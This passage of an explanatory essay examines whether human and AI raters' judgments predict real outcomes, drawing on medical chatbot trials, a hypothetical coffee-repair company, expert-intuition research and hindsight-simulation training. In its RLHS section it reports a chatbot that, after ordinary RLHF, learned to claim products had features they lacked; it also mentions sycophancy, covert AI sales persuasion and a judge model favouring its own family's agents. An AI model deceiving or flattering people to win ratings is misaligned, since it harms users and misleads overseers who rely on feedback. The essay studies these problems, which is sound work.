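OpenAI points out that tests can also reject a correct solution that takes a different approach, because programmers write them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem.

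The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, and none of the models could revise their work after criticism, though human contributors normally do. So the approval rates are weak evidence of what AI can achieve today.

The maintainers' decisions are also judgments, and some are easier to check than others. Anyone can check whether a solution breaks other code by running it. An objection to style is partly a prediction that the code will be harder to understand or change later, and METR did not check whether it was. Researchers could test that prediction by asking other programmers to extend approved and rejected solutions, without telling them which were which, and comparing how long the work took and how many bugs it introduced.

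## Medical answers that raters prefer and what patients do with them

A programmer can run AI-written code to see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot about a lump or a cough has to decide what to do with the answer and may never learn whether it was right. Researchers first asked clinicians which replies were better, and only later began following patients.

### Chatbot and physician replies on Reddit

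The best-known early comparison is by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They randomly selected 195 questions posted in October 2022 on a Reddit forum where verified health professionals volunteer answers. A physician had replied to each question. In December, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers gave ChatGPT the same questions. Three health professionals from a team of five then compared each pair of anonymized replies.

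| | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, out of 585 evaluations | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Average quality, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Average empathy, out of 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |

Ayers and colleagues didn't measure patient outcomes, so nobody knows whether the people who asked would have been better off with the chatbot's advice. The evaluators, who were also co-authors, didn't score accuracy separately.

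The chatbot's replies were four times as long as the physicians', and raters often favour length. To allow for this, the researchers compared the chatbot's replies with only the longer physician replies. The chatbot's share of preferences fell to 71.4% against physician replies above the median length and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. But the longest quarter began at about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's replies ran to at least 168, so the chatbot's reply was probably still longer in most of these comparisons. Length, or the completeness that comes with it, seems to explain part of the preference, but we can't tell how much.

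In one published example, all three evaluators preferred a chatbot's reply to a physician's, although they gave the physician's a higher score for quality. Someone had run into a metal bar and had a headache, a sore neck and a lump on the head. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any of them appeared within 24 hours. This reply scored 4.67 for quality, against 4.33 for the chatbot's, but only 2.33 for empathy, against 4.67.

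Leaving names off the replies may not have hidden which ones were written by AI. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, evaluators recognised the chatbot's replies as AI-written in 209 of 210 attempts. Physicians outperformed ChatGPT, although their median reply was 77 words long and the chatbot's was 186. Longer replies therefore aren't always rated higher, but evaluators may also have marked the chatbot down because they recognised its replies as AI-written.

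Newer models still do well in such comparisons. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies to Reddit health questions in ten areas. More than 90% of ratings were favourable in nine areas for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in seven for GPT-5. For replies from people tagged as physicians, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable in nine areas. The comparison is again with unpaid forum volunteers, who have little reason to write as carefully as they would to their own patients.

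For a preferred reply to improve someone's health, several more things have to go right, and researchers can measure each of them separately.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the reply | The reply appeals to those raters | The advice may be wrong |
| The answer is correct | The model knew enough, given the facts it received | A patient may leave out facts or misread the answer |
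| The patient or clinician decides correctly | Someone could use the answer | The illness may take the same course anyway |
| Patients do better than a comparison group | The whole arrangement helped those patients | Other patients, clinics or models may give different results |

A failure at the last stage doesn't reveal where the benefit was lost, so it helps to have evidence from the earlier stages too.

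### Empathy as a cue

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the Reddit comparison with online participants as raters. They too gave the chatbot's replies higher scores for empathy and quality, and they liked and trusted them more. The researchers coded the wording and found that the chatbot offered more validation, more praise for seeking help and more encouragement to follow up. Its language was also less directive and seemed less hurried.

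Participants also rated a reply as more empathic when they thought a physician had written it, whoever the real author was. Chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician received the highest empathy ratings.

Empathy is poor evidence that medical advice is correct, because a chatbot can add a sympathetic sentence to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. Ayers and colleagues found that replies with higher empathy scores also tended to have higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.59 for physicians' replies and 0.32 for the chatbot's. But the same evaluators gave both scores, and an evaluator who liked a reply could easily have raised both.

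Empathy may still be valuable in itself. A frightened person who feels understood might be more willing to see a doctor, or might feel reassured enough to stay at home when they shouldn't. Neither study tracked what people did afterwards. A less directive style could also do harm when someone needs to go to hospital immediately.

### When patients and clinicians rate the same conversation

For *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from both patients and clinicians. In the study, 802 American adults used one of two kinds of chatbot in Google's health app to prepare for a medical visit. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but one had minimal instructions while the other worked through a fixed set of steps, such as asking about the patient's situation, explaining what to expect and drawing up questions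 for the doctor.

Patients and clinicians both favoured the structured chatbot. Clinicians judged 67.2% of its conversations comprehensive, compared with 50.6% for the other chatbot, and 73.8% of its users felt prepared, compared with 57.0%. But Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. These results are compatible, because the extra structure could raise both averages even if patients and clinicians liked different conversations.

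Tan and colleagues conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. They are probably right, but the lack of correlation between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one clinician reviewed each conversation, and the reviews covered only conversations that patients had finished. More than 90% of these got good marks for safety and for appropriateness, which left little variation in the clinicians' ratings for the patients' ratings to correlate with.

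Two weeks later, the researchers also asked patients how the visit had gone. Only 59 of those who answered had seen a clinician, and 13 of these had used the minimal chatbot. The visit had matched expectations for 78.3% of the structured chatbot's users and 69.2% of the minimal chatbot's users. One more "yes" among the 13 would have raised their figure to 76.9%, so we can't tell from this follow-up whether feeling prepared led to a better visit.

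### What gets lost in the conversation

A model that diagnoses correctly from a doctor's written summary may fail with a patient who doesn't mention the important symptom. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used AI models on written medical cases. When the models read the cases directly, the right condition was among their top three suggestions 94.9% of the time. When a person relayed the case in conversation, this fell to 34.5%. Breda and colleagues attribute most of the drop to people leaving out details or getting them wrong. The participants were describing someone else's symptoms from a page, so people who are actually ill might do better or worse.

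Breda and colleagues therefore studied people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users talked to one of five randomly assigned versions of a Gemini chatbot. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked questions to get more information. The researchers counted it as a success if the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a health professional.

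The two versions built around standard medical-history questions succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four versions that asked for information were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. So a chatbot can get some of the missing information by asking for it.

This is a problem for anyone who rates single answers, because a rater can't see what the patient left out. A reply that only asks a question may also look unhelpful beside a long answer that seems complete. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, when a patient's description is vague, a targeted question with a brief safety warning may be better than a long answer that mixes home remedies with emergency advice.

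In the Fitbit study, clinicians' preferences matched their later judgments of accuracy. For each of 517 conversations, a clinician ranked three unlabelled lists of possible diagnoses, one from the chatbot and two from other clinicians. The chatbot's list ranked first more than half the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Once the raters could see the diagnosis the patient had reported, they also judged the chatbot's lists more accurate (odds ratio 2.56).

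Preference may have worked better here because a list of conditions leaves little room for padding or sympathy. But the agreement is between overall results, which don't show how often the preferred list was the more accurate one in individual cases. The comparison also somewhat favoured the chatbot, since the other clinicians had to work from its interview and couldn't ask their own questions.

A patient who knows the likely condition must still decide what to do about it. According to *CARE-Bench*, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. However, *Evaluation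 format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests affects how often a model appears to fail. The ChatGPT Health test also used written cases, so it can't show what a worried person would have done after reading the reply.

Google tested a diagnostic chatbot with 98 patients at a Boston clinic before their appointments. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that none of the chats met the study's safety criteria for ending a conversation early, but that supervising physicians stepped in with corrections or extra information in up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the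 chatbot helped patients.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The most direct evidence about patients' health comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. As they fill in the medical record, a tool called AI Consult checks it using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Patients never see the tool, which shows the officer a green mark if it finds no concern, a yellow one for advice, and a red one for a warning that the officer must acknowledge.

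Two studies have tested the tool. Penda and OpenAI together ran the first, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers at each clinic. The second, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial with 103 officers and analysed results for 9,347 patients.

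| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
| Patients' results with the tool | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days | 2.2% had treatment failure within 14 days |
| Patients' results without it | 4.3% | 2.0% |
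| Statistical test | p = 0.23 | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) |

Experts in both studies thought the care was better, and neither study detected a difference in patients' health.

Some of the improvement the experts saw may have been in the notes rather than in the care. The 108 physicians who rated visits for Korom and colleagues saw only the written record. By the end of the study, officers with the tool were writing notes with a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. An officer who asked the right question but didn't write it down would have seemed not to have asked it. The largest fall in errors, 32%, was in history-taking. However, officers with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines, which longer notes can't easily explain.

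Patients' behaviour was no better a guide to quality. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere after receiving an inappropriate medicine, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suspect patients were satisfied when they got the medicine they felt they needed, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere might reward unnecessary prescriptions.

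### A null result and evidence of no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that a treatment does nothing or that the study was too small to detect an effect. The interval around the estimate helps distinguish these possibilities. For the 2025 figures, it runs from roughly 13 fewer unwell patients per 1,000 to 3 more. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call, which adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include.

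Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool in their trial prevented 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. That range makes a large benefit unlikely, and they conclude that any benefit is probably modest. But only about 20 patients per 1,000 had treatment failure without the tool, so preventing 5 would remove a quarter of the failures, and running the model cost about four US cents per patient. The trial did not settle whether the tool achieves that reduction.

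The best estimate favours the tool, even though its patients had slightly more failures (2.2% against 2.0%), because the estimate adjusts for differences between clinics and officers. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the tool's patients but only 9% of the others, so the raw percentages partly compare different clinics.

A tool can reduce treatment errors and still leave patients' health nearly unchanged. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, or one in every 14 visits. Suppose that one treatment error in ten leads to treatment failure, because most patients would recover anyway or come back in time. The tool would then prevent about 7 failures per 1,000, which is well inside the trial's interval. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 failures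 per 1,000 to 15. It would need still more because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

Some of the tool's advice also went unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts judged their decisions about it unjustified in 71.6%. Advice that experts rate highly can therefore make little difference to patients if clinicians don't act on it.

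Treatment plans got better ratings with the tool, but antibiotic use among patients with a fever did not measurably improve. Officers used antibiotics correctly in 42% of these cases with the tool and 46% without it. The difference was not significant, and the sample of only 315 patients could have been too small to detect a real change in either direction.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might give better advice, but that alone would not make officers follow it. Testing whether patients' health improved would still require a trial with thousands of people.

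### Other trials with patients

Trials like the one in Kenya are rare. Basu (2026), commenting on a different chatbot trial, writes that evidence from live clinical care "remains scarce".

Trials of mental health chatbots have had mixed results. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a trial in which chatbot users' symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list. This is evidence of better health, which preference ratings can't provide. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, so the trial can't show whether the improvement came from what the chatbot said or from getting any help at all. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, describes a trial that found no benefit from a health chatbot for people who were pregnant or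 had recently given birth.

*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients* (Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports a small South Korean trial in which dialysis patients received a chatbot that used their own clinical details, a general chatbot, or standard care. After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot had less need for information about their medicines than those with standard care, by 0.64 standard deviations. With 14 patients in each group, the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 1.39 to an increase of 0.12. The difference was therefore not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

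Before that trial, 15 clinical experts compared four AI models on patients' questions and scored GPT-4o highest for accuracy and safety. Both chatbots in the trial used GPT-4o and the same medical information, but after four weeks patients with the general version had significantly more unmet needs than patients with the personalised one. The experts' scores had helped to choose the model, but they couldn't show how much personalising the chatbot would matter to patients.

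## How to check raters' judgments against outcomes

A company can check its raters by recording their judgments and later comparing them with the results. Most potential problems depend on decisions the company makes before collecting any data. In a hypothetical company that services café coffee machines, an AI writes repair instructions, raters score them, and technicians carry them out.

### Choosing the outcome and recording the scores

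The company should write down which outcome it will measure before anyone sees a result. It chooses the minutes a technician saves compared with the usual time for that fault, and counts zero if the fault returns within 30 days. Without such a rule, someone could try ten outcomes and report whichever one the ratings predicted best. If the ratings were worthless and the ten outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05.

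A badly chosen outcome can make worthless ratings look sound. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between AI customer-service agents and simulated customers. The raters agreed closely, but in 23 of the 40 conversations they found satisfactory (57.5%), the agent had failed to do what the customer needed. That was almost the same as the failure rate for all 150 conversations (57.3%). The raters' scores for respect, clarity and helpfulness predicted success no better. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, with an interval from about −0.30 to 0.01, so the sample was large enough to show that a useful positive correlation is unlikely.

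An AI judge that could also see the agent's actions and the customer's goal did better. In a larger set, 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all the conversations. So the human raters may have lacked information rather than skill. Real customers might also have noticed a missing refund that someone reading a transcript would overlook.

Raters should score every output before its outcome is known, including those that don't worry them. OpenAI's testers apparently did not do this. Raters should also score individual traits, because an overall score alone can hide a useful observation. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an AI judge's scores for the correctness of proposed product changes correlated 0.74 with live test results, while its overall scores correlated 0.67. Human raters' scores might not show the same pattern.

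The coffee company asks raters to score two traits, how confident the instructions sound and how well they make the technician test a suspect part before replacing it. Raters also give an overall score from 1 to 10. A program counts the words and measures how closely the steps match the manufacturer's manual.

### Following up low scores

Normally the company would send technicians only the best-rated 400 of every 1,000 instructions. Because of this range restriction, a correlation of 0.15 between ratings and time saved across all 1,000 would fall to about 0.08 among the top 400.

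So the company also picks 200 of the 600 rejected instructions at random. A senior technician checks them for hazards, finds none and sends them out. Each one stands for three rejected instructions, so the analysis counts it three times. The unequal weights reduce precision somewhat, and the full set of 600 results gives about as much precision as 450 equally weighted ones.

A hospital can't do this with advice that its clinicians consider dangerous. It could instead have raters judge advice about past patients whose diagnosis is now certain, without telling the raters the diagnosis. That would show whether raters recognise correct advice, but not what patients would have done with it.

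The company then puts all the raters on a common scale, as some baseball clubs do with scouts' grades. This is fair only if the company assigned instructions to raters at random.

Rescaling raters' scores can't remove favouritism. Bodhwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 graded about 0.8 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This difference did little harm because the two ranked the agents similarly. But Opus also favoured agents built on Claude models by about 0.75 points.

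### How many cases to collect

Small correlations take many cases to detect. For an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, the number is approximately:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

This calculation gives 783 cases for a true correlation of 0.1, 194 for 0.2 and 85 for 0.3. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) also lists 783 for a correlation of 0.1. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes* gives a shortcut that is close enough for planning: 8/r², where r is the true correlation.

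These figures are for outcomes, not ratings. If ten raters score the same 80 instructions, there are 800 ratings but only 80 outcomes. Adding raters makes each instruction's score less noisy, which can raise the correlation, but it isn't a substitute for observing more repairs.

Following up rejected instructions also reduces the number of cases the company needs. By the formula, it would need about 350 equally weighted cases to detect the correlation of 0.15 across all instructions, but about 1,100 to detect the weaker correlation among the top 400.

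### Comparing cue weights with validity

Next the company uses regression to fit the lens model's two equations, one for the overall rating and one for time saved. It measures every variable in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.30 means the prediction is 0.30 standard deviations higher when that cue is one standard deviation higher and the other cues stay the same.

| Cue | Correlation with rating | Coefficient for rating | Correlation with time saved | Coefficient for time saved |
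|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Match with manual | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Confident tone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Testing the part first | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Length correlates with time saved, but instructions that test the part first also tend to be longer (the two cues correlate 0.50, and the others are unrelated). When the regression controls for testing first, the estimated coefficient for length is about zero. Each coefficient for time saved could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, so length may still matter slightly.

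The company also wants to know whether raters tell it anything that its program doesn't.

| Information used | Correlation with time saved | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating only | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| Length and manual match | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| Length, manual match and overall rating | 0.26 | 6.9% |
| Length, manual match and both trait scores | 0.36 | 13.0% |
| Everything | 0.37 | 13.4% |

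Raters add a lot to the program by noticing whether the instructions include a test of the part, but they lose most of that benefit when they form an overall opinion. A manager who tested only the overall rating would miss this and conclude that raters add almost nothing.

The company can now decide what to do about each cue. It gives length no weight, but keeps counting words in case the AI starts padding its instructions. It leaves checking the match with the manual to the program. It tells raters to ignore confident tone, and could have another model rewrite all the instructions in the same plain style before raters see them. It keeps the score for testing the part and gives it the largest weight. The overall score adds too little to use, but the company still collects it for some instructions, because raters may notice a new kind of fault that has no trait score yet.

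Before relying on the new formula, the company should try it on repairs it didn't use to fit the coefficients. It should also check whether testing the part causes the savings. The AI might include a test mainly for faults it understands well, in which case adding tests to its other instructions would save no time. To find out, the company could add the test to a random half of suitable instructions and compare the repairs.

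### Checking again after retraining

If the company trains its AI on the new formula, the AI will probably learn to put a test in every set of instructions, even when the test is pointless. The presence of a test, which had been the best cue, could then become the least informative one. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained with RLHF.

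Users also change. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how users' requests depend on both the users and the model, so a fixed set of old requests and a live trial can give different results. The company should therefore take the cases for each new check from current repairs.

Repeated checks will catch only large changes unless the company collects many cases. By Cohen's figures, detecting a fall in a correlation from 0.46 to 0.20 takes 177 cases per model, and detecting a smaller fall, from 0.30 to about 0.21, takes 1,573 per model. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the full check when something relevant changes, such as the judge or the set of models being compared, rather than on fixed dates.

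They also recommend a check when the candidates are nearly equal, as is common in release decisions. Their AI judge's ranking of 25 agents correlated 0.94 with the ranking by actual success. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. A judge who can tell good models from bad ones may therefore still be little help in choosing between two successive versions of a model.

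### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some raters deserve more trust than others even before anyone has checked their judgments. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman, known for studying experts' errors, and Klein, known for studying their skill, agreed on two requirements for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict results, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

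Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both requirements. They could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and found cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers are unlikely to have the same skill, because traders would already have used any public cue that predicted the price.

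An expert's confidence is a poor guide to how accurate their judgments are. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback when their judgments affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had picked out. Baseball clubs may have done something similar when they gave tall pitchers more chances to start and then observed that starters were tall.

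Expertise in one task doesn't always extend to another, even a closely related one. Programmers quickly learn whether code runs, but in METR's first trial they were badly wrong about whether AI saved them time. Paid annotators often never find out how the outputs they scored turned out. A company could improve their judgment by sending them those results, including results for the outputs they rejected.

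Kahneman and Klein write that baseball scouts had "ample opportunities" to learn but were still swayed by a player's looks. That seems a little unfair to the scouts, since clubs needed four or five years to judge a scout's reports on young players. The evidence for intuition is also weakened by the fact that studies of skilled professionals often identify experts by asking their colleagues, so some of these experts may be well regarded without having a good record.

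### Judgment or a formula

Even experts who notice the right things may combine them badly. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' predictions and simple statistical formulas, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also describe Grove and colleagues' 2000 review of 136 studies. Formulas did better in 63, experts in 8, and neither was clearly better in the other 65.

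The formula doesn't need ideal weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reports that psychology students' test scores, grades and the selectivity of their previous college, weighted equally, correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's opinions correlated 0.19. This comparison is unfair to the committee, since only 23 students had usable committee ratings and the committee had admitted all of them, which restricts the range. In the coffee example, if the company added the manual match to the score for testing the part, with equal weights, the sum would correlate 0.35 with time saved, compared with 0.36 for the best weights.

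A formula can even outperform the judge it imitates. Lewis Goldberg fitted an equation to each of 29 clinicians' past diagnoses and used it to make new ones. By Dawes's count, 26 of the equations were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Unlike a person, an equation always gives the same answer for the same case.

The main defense of experts is that someone has to decide what goes into the formula. Dawes agrees, and his best example is the pathologists whose severity grades for Hodgkin's disease had no correlation with how long patients lived. They had also recorded separate features of each slide, and these predicted survival when a regression combined them. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but lost it when they formed an overall grade, as the coffee company's raters did.

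Formulas also have requirements that AI ratings often don't meet. Kahneman and Klein list a complete enough set of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Conditions do change when a developer retrains its model every few weeks. Nate Silver's forecasting system didn't have a complete enough set of variables because it lacked fastball speeds.

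The record in medicine is less one-sided than Meehl's review suggests. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few studies, and in those the rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. Rules that missed fewer cases of disease usually raised more false alarms. Doctors can often use facts that the rule leaves out, whereas many of the earlier studies gave experts and formulas much the same information.

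### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Companies can't always wait for outcomes before training a model. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest simulating the outcome and showing it to raters before they give feedback. The researchers tried this on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the full details of three products, but the customer has to ask for them. Training then works as follows:

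1. The customer talks to the chatbot and buys one product or none.
2. A language model called the world model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K. What the chatbot said about the television doesn't affect this result.
3. An evaluator who has seen the results compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences, using the same algorithms as ordinary RLHF.

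Language models also simulated the customers and evaluators during training. Each task used 10,000 comparisons. To measure whether the advice had helped, Liang and colleagues defined a score called true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, the score is 0.67 if a customer spends $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000.

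After ordinary RLHF, a small model, Llama-2-7b, received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. When the same model was trained with hindsight feedback instead, its rating was 0.41 and its true utility was 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to play the customer with chatbots built on a newer model, Llama-3-8b. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

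| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen no difference between the two chatbots. The RLHS chatbot's first ratings correlated with true utility (p = 0.0005), but the other chatbot's showed no detectable relation (p = 0.47). The raters came from the same pool and answered the same question, so how well their first ratings predicted true utility depended on how the developer had trained the chatbot.

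The simulation may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that this does less harm than it seems, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by persuasion and so has no incentive to deceive the customer. When they replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

That is encouraging, but the argument covers only errors that the chatbot's words could cause. The chatbot also influences what the customer buys. If the world model wrongly predicts that one brand of refrigerator never breaks down, evaluators will see happy owners of that brand, and training will reward the chatbot for recommending it. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because predicting the outcome mostly meant looking up a feature in a table, which is much easier than predicting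 whether a refrigerator will last ten years.

The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of true consequences, a comparison of two chatbots is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof doesn't cover a simulator that gets those steps wrong.

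Developers can test a simulator on decisions whose results they already have. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) describes such a test for simulated users of a food recommendation service. For each of 55 past experiments, the researchers gave the simulator only information from before the experiment, then compared its predictions with what real users had done. A simulator that fails this test shouldn't supply outcomes for training.

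### Slow and misleading outcomes

When the real outcome takes years, a company can use an earlier result in its place, provided that it checks how strongly the two are correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, ratings that correlate 0.5 with the early result may correlate only 0.15 with the real outcome. To measure how strongly the two are correlated, the company needs to keep following some cases until the real outcome is known.

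Meta has tested a chain of this kind on a real AI assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, then converted its scores into predictions of engagement over a week. They made every prediction before the live experiment began. In eight experiments after they had fixed the method, its F1 score was 81%. F1 is high only when a method catches most real changes and raises few false alarms. The classifier's raw scores had an F1 of 34% and got the direction wrong in 31 of 113 comparisons, while the converted scores never got it wrong.

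This is a much better test than most ratings get, but Li and colleagues decided how to analyse the results only after seeing them. The classifier also learned from users' behaviour rather than raters' opinions. The test shows only that Meta can predict engagement, which can rise because a chatbot is useful or because it flatters people.

Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't show whether an AI helped them or only persuaded them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers had AI models try to sell people particular books. Afterwards, people in every condition were about equally confident that their book suited them, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the persuasion.

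Users may also mark down a more accurate assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told one version of a model to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user pressed it to accept a wrong answer, it was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for a very sycophantic one. Yet people rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. An AI grader found the emails people wrote with its help no better or worse than the rest. But each version had only about 50 writers, and by Cohen's figures a study needs 64 per group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

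It is sensible to also measure a second outcome that would get worse if the first improved for a bad reason. The coffee company did this by refusing to count time saved on repairs that didn't last. A chatbot company could measure return visits and also test whether users made correct decisions, and decide in advance what to do if one rises and the other falls.

### When the reader's response is the outcome

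Poetry is different because part of a poem's purpose is to move its readers. A rater's preference therefore partly measures a poem's quality, rather than only predicting it. A company still has to decide which readers' responses to count and when to collect them.

Outside raters may be poor substitutes for the people the work is for. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for recipes and do-it-yourself projects. Annotators who read the conversations afterwards agreed well with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but much less with the users' own ratings (0.24). *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) found that quality scores for AI summaries of search results correlated only weakly with users' satisfaction. Annotators and users would probably disagree more about poems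 than they do about recipes.

A reader's first impression of a poem may also be a poor guide to their later opinion of it. Someone who spends a minute on each of two poems might choose the one with regular rhymes and an obvious moral, then forget it by the evening. To test raters' judgments, researchers could record their choices, give the same poems to ordinary readers, and ask those readers a month later which ones they remembered or had reread. Raters whose choices predicted the readers' answers would have shown some skill.

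That test would still favour memorable poems over good ones, since advertising jingles are memorable too. Critics could add scores for traits such as freshness of language, but a regression can't find the right weights without an agreed outcome to predict. Dawes faced the same difficulty with graduate admissions, where nobody could measure the long-term success the committee cared about. He suggested choosing traits that probably matter and combining them with simple weights. Critics would have to argue for both the traits and the weights, and a company that trained a model on the resulting scores would be adopting those critics' taste.
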